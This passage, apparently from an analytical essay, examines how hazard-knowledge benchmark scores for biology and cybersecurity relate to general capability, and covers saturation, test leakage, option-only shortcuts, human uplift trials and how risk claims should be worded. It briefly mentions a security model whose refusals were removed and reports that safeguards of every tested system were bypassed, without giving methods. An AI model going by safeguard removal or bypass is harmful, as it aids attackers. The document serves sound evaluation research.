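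Similar limits apply at the top. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* notes that most publicly described multiple-choice tests of biological risk have quickly become saturated, meaning that the best models score close to the maximum. As scores flatten out, a straight line predicts too much for the strongest models and gives them negative residuals that have nothing to do with safety. An S-shaped curve fits such data better:

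H = 25 + 75 / (1 + e^−(a + bC))

The curve's predictions always stay between 25% and 100%. But even the right curve can't distinguish two strong models if both answer nearly every question correctly.

### Reasons for a high score

Specialised training is the most obvious cause of a positive residual. *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Base-8B Technical Report* (2025) describes a clear example. Kassianik, Saglam and colleagues, mostly at Cisco, trained Meta's Llama 3.1 8B further on 5.1 billion tokens of cybersecurity text to make Foundation-Sec-8B. The table compares Foundation-Sec-8B with the original model and with a general model almost nine times as large.

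| Test | Llama 3.1 8B | Foundation-Sec-8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing a reported flaw to its underlying type of weakness | 63.0% | 72.0% | 70.9% |
| Threat intelligence questions | 62.3% | 66.2% | 67.8% |
| CyberMetric (general security questions) | 84.8% | 84.8% | 91.8% |
| SecBench (security knowledge and reasoning) | 73.5% | 72.3% | 83.2% |

The MMLU score fell from 61.7% to 59.3%, so the paired residual on the first test is 9.0 + 2.4*b*. That is at least nine points as long as the slope *b* isn't negative, meaning that hazard scores don't fall as capability rises. But the extra training brought no improvement on CyberMetric and SecBench. The model got better at two kinds of security work, so someone who ran only the first test would overestimate how much it had learned about security.

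Some specialised models have almost no residual. WhiteRabbitNeo's developers tuned Llama for offensive security and removed its tendency to refuse. In the same tests, the 8-billion-parameter version scored within a point of the original Llama on all four benchmarks. It may be much more willing to help an attacker, but it showed hardly any extra knowledge on these tests. Suryanto, Naseer and colleagues (2026), in *RedSage*, mixed general educational text into their security training, and their model beat its baselines by up to 5.59 points on security benchmarks and up to 5.05 on general ones. Most of that security gain could be what the trend predicts for a more capable model.

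Another possible cause is that the test questions leaked into the training text. WMDP has been public since March 2024, so any newer model may have seen it. If a model has memorised a share *s* of the questions, its expected score is

H = K + s(100 − K)

where *K* is the score it would get on questions it had never seen. A model that deserves 60% but has memorised a fifth of the test would score 68%. Testers can check for this with new questions of similar difficulty, or with private ones such as the 122 that Li and colleagues held back. Developers can also search their training data for near-copies. Suryanto and colleagues removed every artificial training example whose wording was very close in meaning to a question in their own benchmark, which cost them just 0.31% of that data.

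### Clues in the WMDP questions

A model can also gain points by being good at multiple-choice exams. O'Brien and colleagues found that choosing the longest option every time scores 46% on WMDP biology, probably because question writers tend to word the correct answer more carefully than the wrong ones.

When shown the answer options without the questions, Llama 3.3 70B scored 54.7%, Llama 4 Scout 51.4% and OLMo 2 32B 50.1%. Leaked questions are unlikely to explain these scores, because Llama 3.3 did best and its developer reports that its training data ends in December 2023, before WMDP came out.

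All three models picked the correct option on the 405 questions that the researchers left out of their 868-question robust set. If their successes had been independent of one another, we would expect them to agree on only about 179:

0.547 × 0.514 × 0.501 × 1,273 ≈ 179

The models therefore seem to have used many of the same clues.

The cloze version goes further by hiding the options. The program scores each one by its probability, averaged over its length:

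option score = (1/n) × sum of log(probability of each token, given the question and the earlier tokens)

Here *n* is the number of tokens in the option. Dividing by *n* keeps short answers from having an unfair advantage. The researchers dropped 197 questions that make no sense without visible options, such as those with "all of the above" as an answer.

The 405 questions measure more than exam skill. Filtering lowered the model's score on them from 73.3% to 49.1% with the strong filter and 56.8% with the weak one, but its score on the other 868 fell by only about nine points. If the unfiltered model had relied purely on clues such as length, removing biology papers from its training text should have made little difference. *BenchMarker* (2026), an audit of 12 multiple-choice benchmarks, offers a likely explanation. Models that see only the options can often infer the question and then answer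 it from knowledge. Excluding such cases lowered the audit's estimate of the share of questions with real shortcuts from 83% to 6% on one benchmark.

The robust set therefore probably discards some good questions along with the bad ones. It is also harder than the full test, so researchers can't compare a model's score on it with a trend line calculated from the full test. They first have to rerun every model on the robust set. A real difference in hazard knowledge should produce a residual with the same sign on the full test, the robust set and the cloze version, although its size may vary.

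### Choosing the capability measure

A residual also depends on the measure of general capability. MMLU includes biology and virology, so removing hazardous biology knowledge is likely to lower the MMLU score a little. The trend then predicts a lower hazard score, so the residual shows only part of the intervention's effect.

O'Brien and colleagues avoid this by leaving out four of MMLU's 57 subjects: virology, medical genetics, and high-school and college biology. Suppose an intervention lowers the score in each of these four by 30 points and affects nothing else. If all subjects count equally, full MMLU falls by 4 × 30 / 57, or 2.1 points. With a slope of 0.75, the trend would predict a 1.6-point fall in the hazard score. That is much smaller than CUT's 35 points, but it is more than half of the 2.9-point fall in Anthropic's filtering experiment. The same overlap makes positive residuals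 look too small, because a model with extra training in biology will also do better on MMLU.

The capability score Ren and colleagues used overlaps with biology even more, because one of its twelve benchmarks consists of medical exam questions and another is MMLU itself. Researchers who exclude the neighbouring subjects should still report scores on them separately, as O'Brien and colleagues do for high-school and college biology. Otherwise, they could miss damage to knowledge the model is supposed to keep.

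The other subjects in the capability measure also affect the residuals. In Ren and colleagues' conference version, WMDP biosecurity had a correlation of 0.95 with general knowledge and 0.69 with mathematics. If these are treated as ordinary correlations, the residuals would have 31% of the spread of the hazard scores when the measure is general knowledge and 72% when it is mathematics. Improving a model's mathematics would also create a negative residual under a measure that gives mathematics a lot of weight. General knowledge without biology is therefore the best choice for this subject, though its correlation would probably be somewhat lower than 0.95 because part of that figure comes from the overlap in biology.

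What to compare hacking scores with depends on the purpose. A model that is good at programming may score far above what its general knowledge predicts, simply because programming helps with hacking. That gap matters to someone assessing the danger. A developer who wants to know whether a filter removed hacking skill and spared programming should instead compare hacking scores with scores on coding and debugging tests that contain no security tasks.

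### Which residuals deserve the most attention?

A negative residual matters most in a highly capable model, because a weak model has little hazard knowledge to remove. If a model is as good as its rivals at nearly everything else but scores far below the trend on hazard knowledge, its developer has probably found a way to limit that knowledge without limiting general capability.

The residual should also be larger than the usual scatter, and scores on neighbouring harmless subjects should have fallen little. The residual should persist across test formats, because a fall only in multiple-choice scores may reflect a change in exam skill. A paired baseline matters more than any of these checks for deciding what caused the residual, because without one even a very large residual could still come from an unusual mix of training text. A modest residual is good evidence of an effect if it is measured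 against a paired baseline and researchers have repeated the training runs.

No published result meets all of these standards. CUT's residuals are large and come from paired comparisons, but the models were small by current standards and lost much of their knowledge of student-level virology. *Deep Ignorance* has a paired baseline and two test formats, but its unfiltered model answered only 43% of the robust questions correctly. The Kimi builds are highly capable, but their exploit test may be too small to show that filtering had any effect.

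### Small models that know too much

A positive residual is most likely to escape notice in a small model. A rule that requires safety testing only above a certain level of training compute or general capability assumes that models below that level are close to the trend. Using the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, the extra training for Foundation-Sec-8B took

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (5.1 × 10⁹) ≈ 2.4 × 10²⁰ operations

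This is about a hundredth of the compute for one *Deep Ignorance* model, yet it raised an 8-billion-parameter model to the level of a 70-billion-parameter one on one of the four security tests. A later version with extra training in reasoning scored 69.1% on the threat intelligence questions, compared with 69.2% for Llama 3.3 70B, according to the *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report* (2026).

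*Toward Cybersecurity-Expert Small Language Models* (2025) presents models with 4 to 20 billion parameters. On tasks such as matching software flaws to known types of weakness, the largest beat OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3-mini, and the smallest came second. *Cybersecurity AI (CAI) Dataset* (2026) cites a project that used reinforcement learning to train Llama 3.1 8B on cryptography puzzles from hacking competitions. The share of puzzles the model solved within eight attempts rose from 35% to 88%.

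These results show that specialised training can make a small model unusually good at particular security tasks. They are weaker evidence about how dangerous these models are, because most of the tests cover work that defenders do, such as classifying flaws. The cryptography puzzles are closer to attacking, but they test a narrow skill. None of the reports gives the WMDP scores needed to place these models on the trend.

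Tests of small models also need a check for false alarms. Fort, in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, a post for the security company AISLE, gave inexpensive models, some of them small, a short piece of code containing a serious flaw that Anthropic's far more capable Mythos model had found. All of them spotted it. A reader then suggested trying the corrected code. Fort ran six models three times each on both versions, and all six flagged the flawed code every time. Only one consistently recognised that the corrected version was safe, and three reported a flaw in it on every run. Subtracting false alarms from correct detections gives those three a net score of zero:

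net detection = share of flawed code flagged − share of safe code flagged

The models also had an easier task than Mythos, because Fort had already isolated the relevant code. The forum post *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated* emphasises that the study did not show that a cheap model could find the same flaws on its own in a large body of software.

The problem is more serious in biology. Many specialised biological models work with proteins or DNA and can't take MMLU or WMDP, so they have no capability score and no residual. Their size is also a poor guide to their abilities. *ViroBench* (2026) tested 66 models of DNA and RNA sequences on tasks involving viruses. It also presents a lightweight model that outperformed a much larger original by 67.5%, and attributes this to the range of organisms covered (taxonomic diversity).

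RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* describes an earlier assessment of 57 leading AI biological tools by the research organisation RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience. They placed 13 in the "Red" category, their label for high concern about misuse. The rating is a judgement about what the tools could contribute to an attack, not evidence that anyone has used them in one. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), models trained on biological and chemical data often have public weights and need less compute, which makes safeguards hard to enforce.

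*Risky Business*, from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, warns that if regulators look only at training compute, safeguards for tools below the compute threshold may come too late. Lowering the threshold far enough to include them would also bring in many harmless models. A more precise rule would require testing whenever a developer trains a model on a large amount of virology or exploit material, whatever the model's size.

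## How should the claim that risk rises with scale by default be stated?

Rules that start at a compute threshold rely on the shorthand that risk rises with scale by default. Ren and colleagues make a stronger claim when discussing their WMDP correlations, writing that as models become more capable overall, "their potential for weaponization increases significantly". They then write that more advanced models are more likely to have knowledge that someone could misuse. The scores support this second statement, but an exam can't establish the first, which is about what people could do with a model.

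### From knowledge to risk

Before a model's knowledge can cause harm, someone has to intend harm, get answers out of the model, obtain materials and equipment, and do the practical work competently. For biological attacks, a simplified version is

expected successful attacks = number of attempts × p₁ × p₂ × p₃

Here *p₁* is the chance that an attempt starts from a workable plan, *p₂* is the chance of then obtaining the materials, and *p₃* is the chance of then carrying out the plan. If a model raises *p₁* from 20% to 80% and changes nothing else, the expected number of successful attacks quadruples. If *p₁* was already 90%, perfect knowledge would increase that number by only a ninth. In both cases, the total could stay very small because few people get past the later stages. A hazard score mostly reflects *p₁*, although a capable model might also help with the later stages or encourage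 more people to try.

Controlled trials have measured parts of this chain, and models help novices a lot when the work is on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, 2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems from eight benchmarks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate than those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with models also beat experts without them on three of the four benchmarks that had an expert baseline. The models alone often did better than the novices using them.

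*Novice Uplift?*, a critical blog post about the study, points out that accuracy rose from about 5% to 17%, so the novices were still wrong most of the time. Those rounded figures give a ratio of 3.4. The published ratio of 4.16 presumably comes from a statistical model that adjusts for differences between tasks and people.

The AI Security Institute found that non-experts using leading models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with non-experts using the internet alone. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* described this as "almost five times more likely", but odds are not probabilities. If 30% of the internet group had succeeded, their odds would be 0.30/0.70, or 0.43. Multiplying by 4.7 gives odds of 2.01, which is a 67% chance of success and only 2.2 times as likely. The ratio of odds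 is close to the ratio of probabilities only when success is rare in the internet group, and the institute's summary doesn't give that group's success rate.

The largest laboratory trial found much less help. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with no safety classifiers running. Over eight weeks, participants attempted five tasks that together model how a laboratory makes a virus from a known genetic sequence. Nobody taught them the techniques or told them which materials to choose.

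The main outcome was completing three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 participants with models completed them (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the success rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The results are therefore compatible with models having cut the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubled it. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 40.4% with models and 18.8% without, but the tasks were far harder than they expected.

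The results showed signs of a modest benefit. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of participants succeeded with models and 55.3% without, a difference just short of statistical significance. The researchers also divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the group with models had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. After seeing the low completion rates, they decided to analyze all the tasks together, and estimated that models made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

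A smaller trial at Los Alamos National Laboratory found a difference in the same direction. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked ten employees with no laboratory experience to make bacteria produce a precursor of insulin. Three of the five with ChatGPT finished on their first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. With so few people, chance could easily explain the difference, and experts helped anyone who got stuck.

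OpenAI's o3, which had outperformed 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology protocols, was among the models available in the larger trial, yet it helped novices little. One explanation is that novices lack hands-on skill, which a text conversation can't supply. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026), a reanalysis by RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, suggests that wrong advice from the models also mattered.

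In the DNA assembly task, the original trial counted 56 participants with models as having requested the right DNA fragments. Only 12 of them succeeded, which suggested that most failed at the laboratory work. The reanalysis found that many had requested several fragments and then used the wrong ones. According to their notebooks, only 29 used the right fragments and a suitable method in their last attempt. The success rate at the practical step could therefore have been as high as 41% (12/29), rather than the 21% (12/56) implied by the original count. The higher figure may overstate how well novices in general would do, because people who chose correctly may also have been better at laboratory work.

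Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants. If bad advice was part of what held participants back, more capable models probably also give novices more practical help, even if hands-on skill remains a barrier. The laboratory trials didn't compare stronger models with weaker ones, though, so they don't measure how fast that help increases with capability.

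Even a good measurement of practical assistance isn't a measurement of risk. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials for their trial, and they didn't ask participants to combine the steps into one project. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 experts and experienced forecasters to estimate the chance of a very large human-caused disease outbreak in 2028, counting laboratory accidents as well as attacks. The median estimate was 0.3%. It rose to 0.7% when the forecasters assumed that 25% of novices in a repeat of the trial succeeded with models and 5% without. A fivefold difference in laboratory success therefore went with slightly more than a doubling of estimated risk. The forecasters had mostly overestimated how well novices would do in the real trial, but their judgements show that even people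 who expect uplift to matter don't treat risk as proportional to it.

Knowledge might turn into harm more directly in cyberattacks, because they need no laboratory. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, ran a randomised trial with 157 participants on three simulated attacks, each with several stages. AI made little statistically detectable difference to whether people completed a whole attack, and almost nobody completed the harder ones with or without it. On the easiest attack, access to AI raised completion by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among people with technical backgrounds. Novices gained most at the start, so the models may mostly have helped them get started. The trial ended in January 2026, and the strongest models it used were much weaker at hacking than Opus 5 or Mythos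 5.

Risk also depends on who can get the model to answer. The AI Security Institute reports that, for two models released six months apart, experts needed 40 times as much effort to get past the safeguards of one as those of the other for some kinds of malicious request. A company's newer model may therefore contain more knowledge and still be harder to misuse. But the institute has found ways around the safeguards of every system it has tested.

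### What rises, and with what?

"Scale" can refer to training compute, the number of parameters or general capability. Ren and colleagues measured compute and capability, which were closely related in their models, but the three don't always rise together. Kimi K3.1 Pro started from the same base model as Kimi K3, and more post-training raised the share of Moonshot's exploit tasks it solved from a third to four-fifths. Someone who tracked only parameters or pretraining compute would have predicted no change. Software around a model can also add ability. The AI Security Institute reported that in late 2024 the best such software raised average success on a programming benchmark by almost 40% over the best models with minimal software.

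It is therefore better to say that hazard knowledge rises with general capability, and to name the tests used to calculate the capability score. Compute is still useful for prediction because a developer knows roughly how much compute it will use before it has a model to test.

The word "significantly" has a similar problem. Most readers will take "increases significantly" to mean that the increase is large, but a rank correlation gives only the direction. Ren and colleagues are right in the statistical sense, because a rank correlation of 0.875 among 26 models is very unlikely to be chance. It would pass the usual 5% test even if the models carried only as much information as eight independent ones, one for each developer.

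The size of the increase depends on the test. On WMDP biology, GPT-4 scored about 18 points higher than Zephyr-7B, but Amazon's Nova Premier, released two years after GPT-4, scored less than two points above it. Models were still improving, but WMDP was running out of questions hard enough to measure the improvement. The AI Security Institute found that by late 2025 the best systems were up to 90% better than human experts at troubleshooting laboratory experiments.

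In this claim, "by default" means only "under the recipes that developers used for the models in the sample". Readers can easily miss this condition and take the phrase as a statement about the nature of AI. In the forum discussion of the study, adamk explained that an earlier draft had emphasized this condition more. That draft sorted models into classes by the techniques used to build them, and he thought the correlations made most sense when calculated within a class, or even within a single family of models.

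### A better wording

A more defensible version of the claim is longer:

> Among models built by the usual methods of their time, the more capable ones have more hazardous knowledge. A more capable model built without a measure to reduce that knowledge will probably have more of it too. Developers can find out how much a given measure removes only by applying it and comparing the result with a paired baseline.

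The first sentence describes existing models and has strong support. The second is a forecast and is less certain, particularly for a model with an unusual mix of training text. The third is about method, and scores from untreated models, however many, cannot replace the comparison it requires.

Moonshot's filter and the one in the protein experiment made the rise in hazard knowledge smaller but did not stop it. It would therefore be shorter but misleading to say that hazard knowledge rises with capability unless developers do something about it, because "unless" implies that any measure stops the rise.

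The longer wording also makes it harder to conclude that reducing hazard knowledge is futile. A developer who hears only that risk rises with scale might decide that the only way to avoid a dangerous model is to build a weak one. According to the third sentence, the effect of a mitigation has to be measured, and for biology, several measurements already show large, selective reductions in hazard knowledge in small models.

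One treated model does not refute the trend either, because the first two sentences concern only models whose developers took no such measure. A government that cited a filtered model as proof that capable models had become safe would have no reason to expect the next developer's unfiltered model to be safe.

The wording leaves out "risk" because a hazard score alone doesn't measure how dangerous a model is. Mid-2025 models did very well on biology exams, but their help made no detectable difference to how many novices finished the core laboratory tasks. Hazard scores still matter, because a model that lacks the knowledge can't pass it on from memory, and the trials suggest that better advice would have let more novices reach the practical stage. Statements about risk should be based on the fuller testing that a high score can trigger.

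### When the claim expires

The claim describes current practice, so it can become outdated even if it was correct when made. If most developers start filtering hazardous text, filtering becomes part of the default, and the old trend no longer predicts the next model's risk.

During the changeover, the overall trend could even reverse. Take the invented trend from earlier, in which untreated models score 50 + 4*C*, and suppose that a measure lowers every hazard score by 24 points. The leading developers adopt it first:

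| Model | Capability score | Treated? | Hazard score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | No | 50% |
| B | 2 | No | 58% |
| C | 4 | Yes | 42% |
| D | 6 | Yes | 50% |

Hazard scores rise by four points per unit of capability within both the untreated group and the treated group of models. But a straight line fitted to all four models falls by 0.8 points per unit.

The choice of models matters for the same reason. In the forum discussion, shash42 noted that researchers could artificially lower a correlation by including more models with safety interventions. Anyone repeating the 2024 analysis should therefore fix the list of models before seeing the scores. If nearly everyone filters, the trend among treated models becomes the new default. The filtering experiments suggest that trend would still slope upwards, though less steeply.

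Correlations can also change without deliberate intervention. In their forum post, adamk and colleagues give the example of TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. Its scores seemed only weakly correlated with scale among weaker models, but the correlation later became stronger. A published correlation should therefore include the dates of the models used to calculate it.

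### What developers should report

Most of this depends on information that only developers have. A developer that claims to have reduced hazard knowledge should publish:

- the hazard score in each subject, with and without the measure
- general capability with and without the measure, along with scores on neighbouring harmless subjects
- the format of the test, including the number of questions and attempts, whether the model saw answer options, and how refusals counted
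- how long the reduction lasts under further training, and whether it survives when the missing information is in the prompt

*Deep Ignorance* covers most of this list. The summaries of Kimi K3.1 Pro's release give exploit scores for the filtered and unfiltered builds, but no general score for the unfiltered build and no test of how long the reduction lasts.

Durability needs a number as well as a description. The simplest measure is how much further training the treated model needs to match its baseline, and on what kind of text. In a model with public weights, a reduction that Wikipedia text can undo is much less useful than one that withstands hundreds of millions of tokens of specialist papers. Aguirre and colleagues recommend that regulators require developers to report how much their models could help attackers. Such reports would address risk more directly than an exam score, but the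 trials behind them take months, and a developer can't repeat one for every new version of a filter.

Ren and colleagues doubt that a norm of comparing a model only with itself would last. They argue that once a benchmark becomes popular, there is strong pressure to improve the score simply by making the model more capable. They want to replace the Brier score for the same reason. As an example of a norm being ignored, they cite a set of questions about social groups in which the text supplies the answer. The designers included these questions as a contrast to the ambiguous ones that test for bias, but developers including Google DeepMind have reported results on them as a safety measure. However, Ren and colleagues acknowledge that holding the model constant is common practice in at least one field, the detection of inputs unlike a model's training data.

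Their worry is reasonable, but it applies less to hazard knowledge. A developer that ignores the norm and compares its new model with an older, weaker one will usually make the new model look worse. Developers are more likely to abuse scores by publishing a low one with no baseline, leaving readers to assume that a safety measure produced it. Ruling out the other causes of a low score requires the paired baseline with or without the norm.

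For filtering, few companies would pay to train that baseline at full size, but they could train pairs at several smaller sizes, as the GRAM team did, and publish how the effect changes with size. The developer should then label any figure for the full-size model as an extrapolation.
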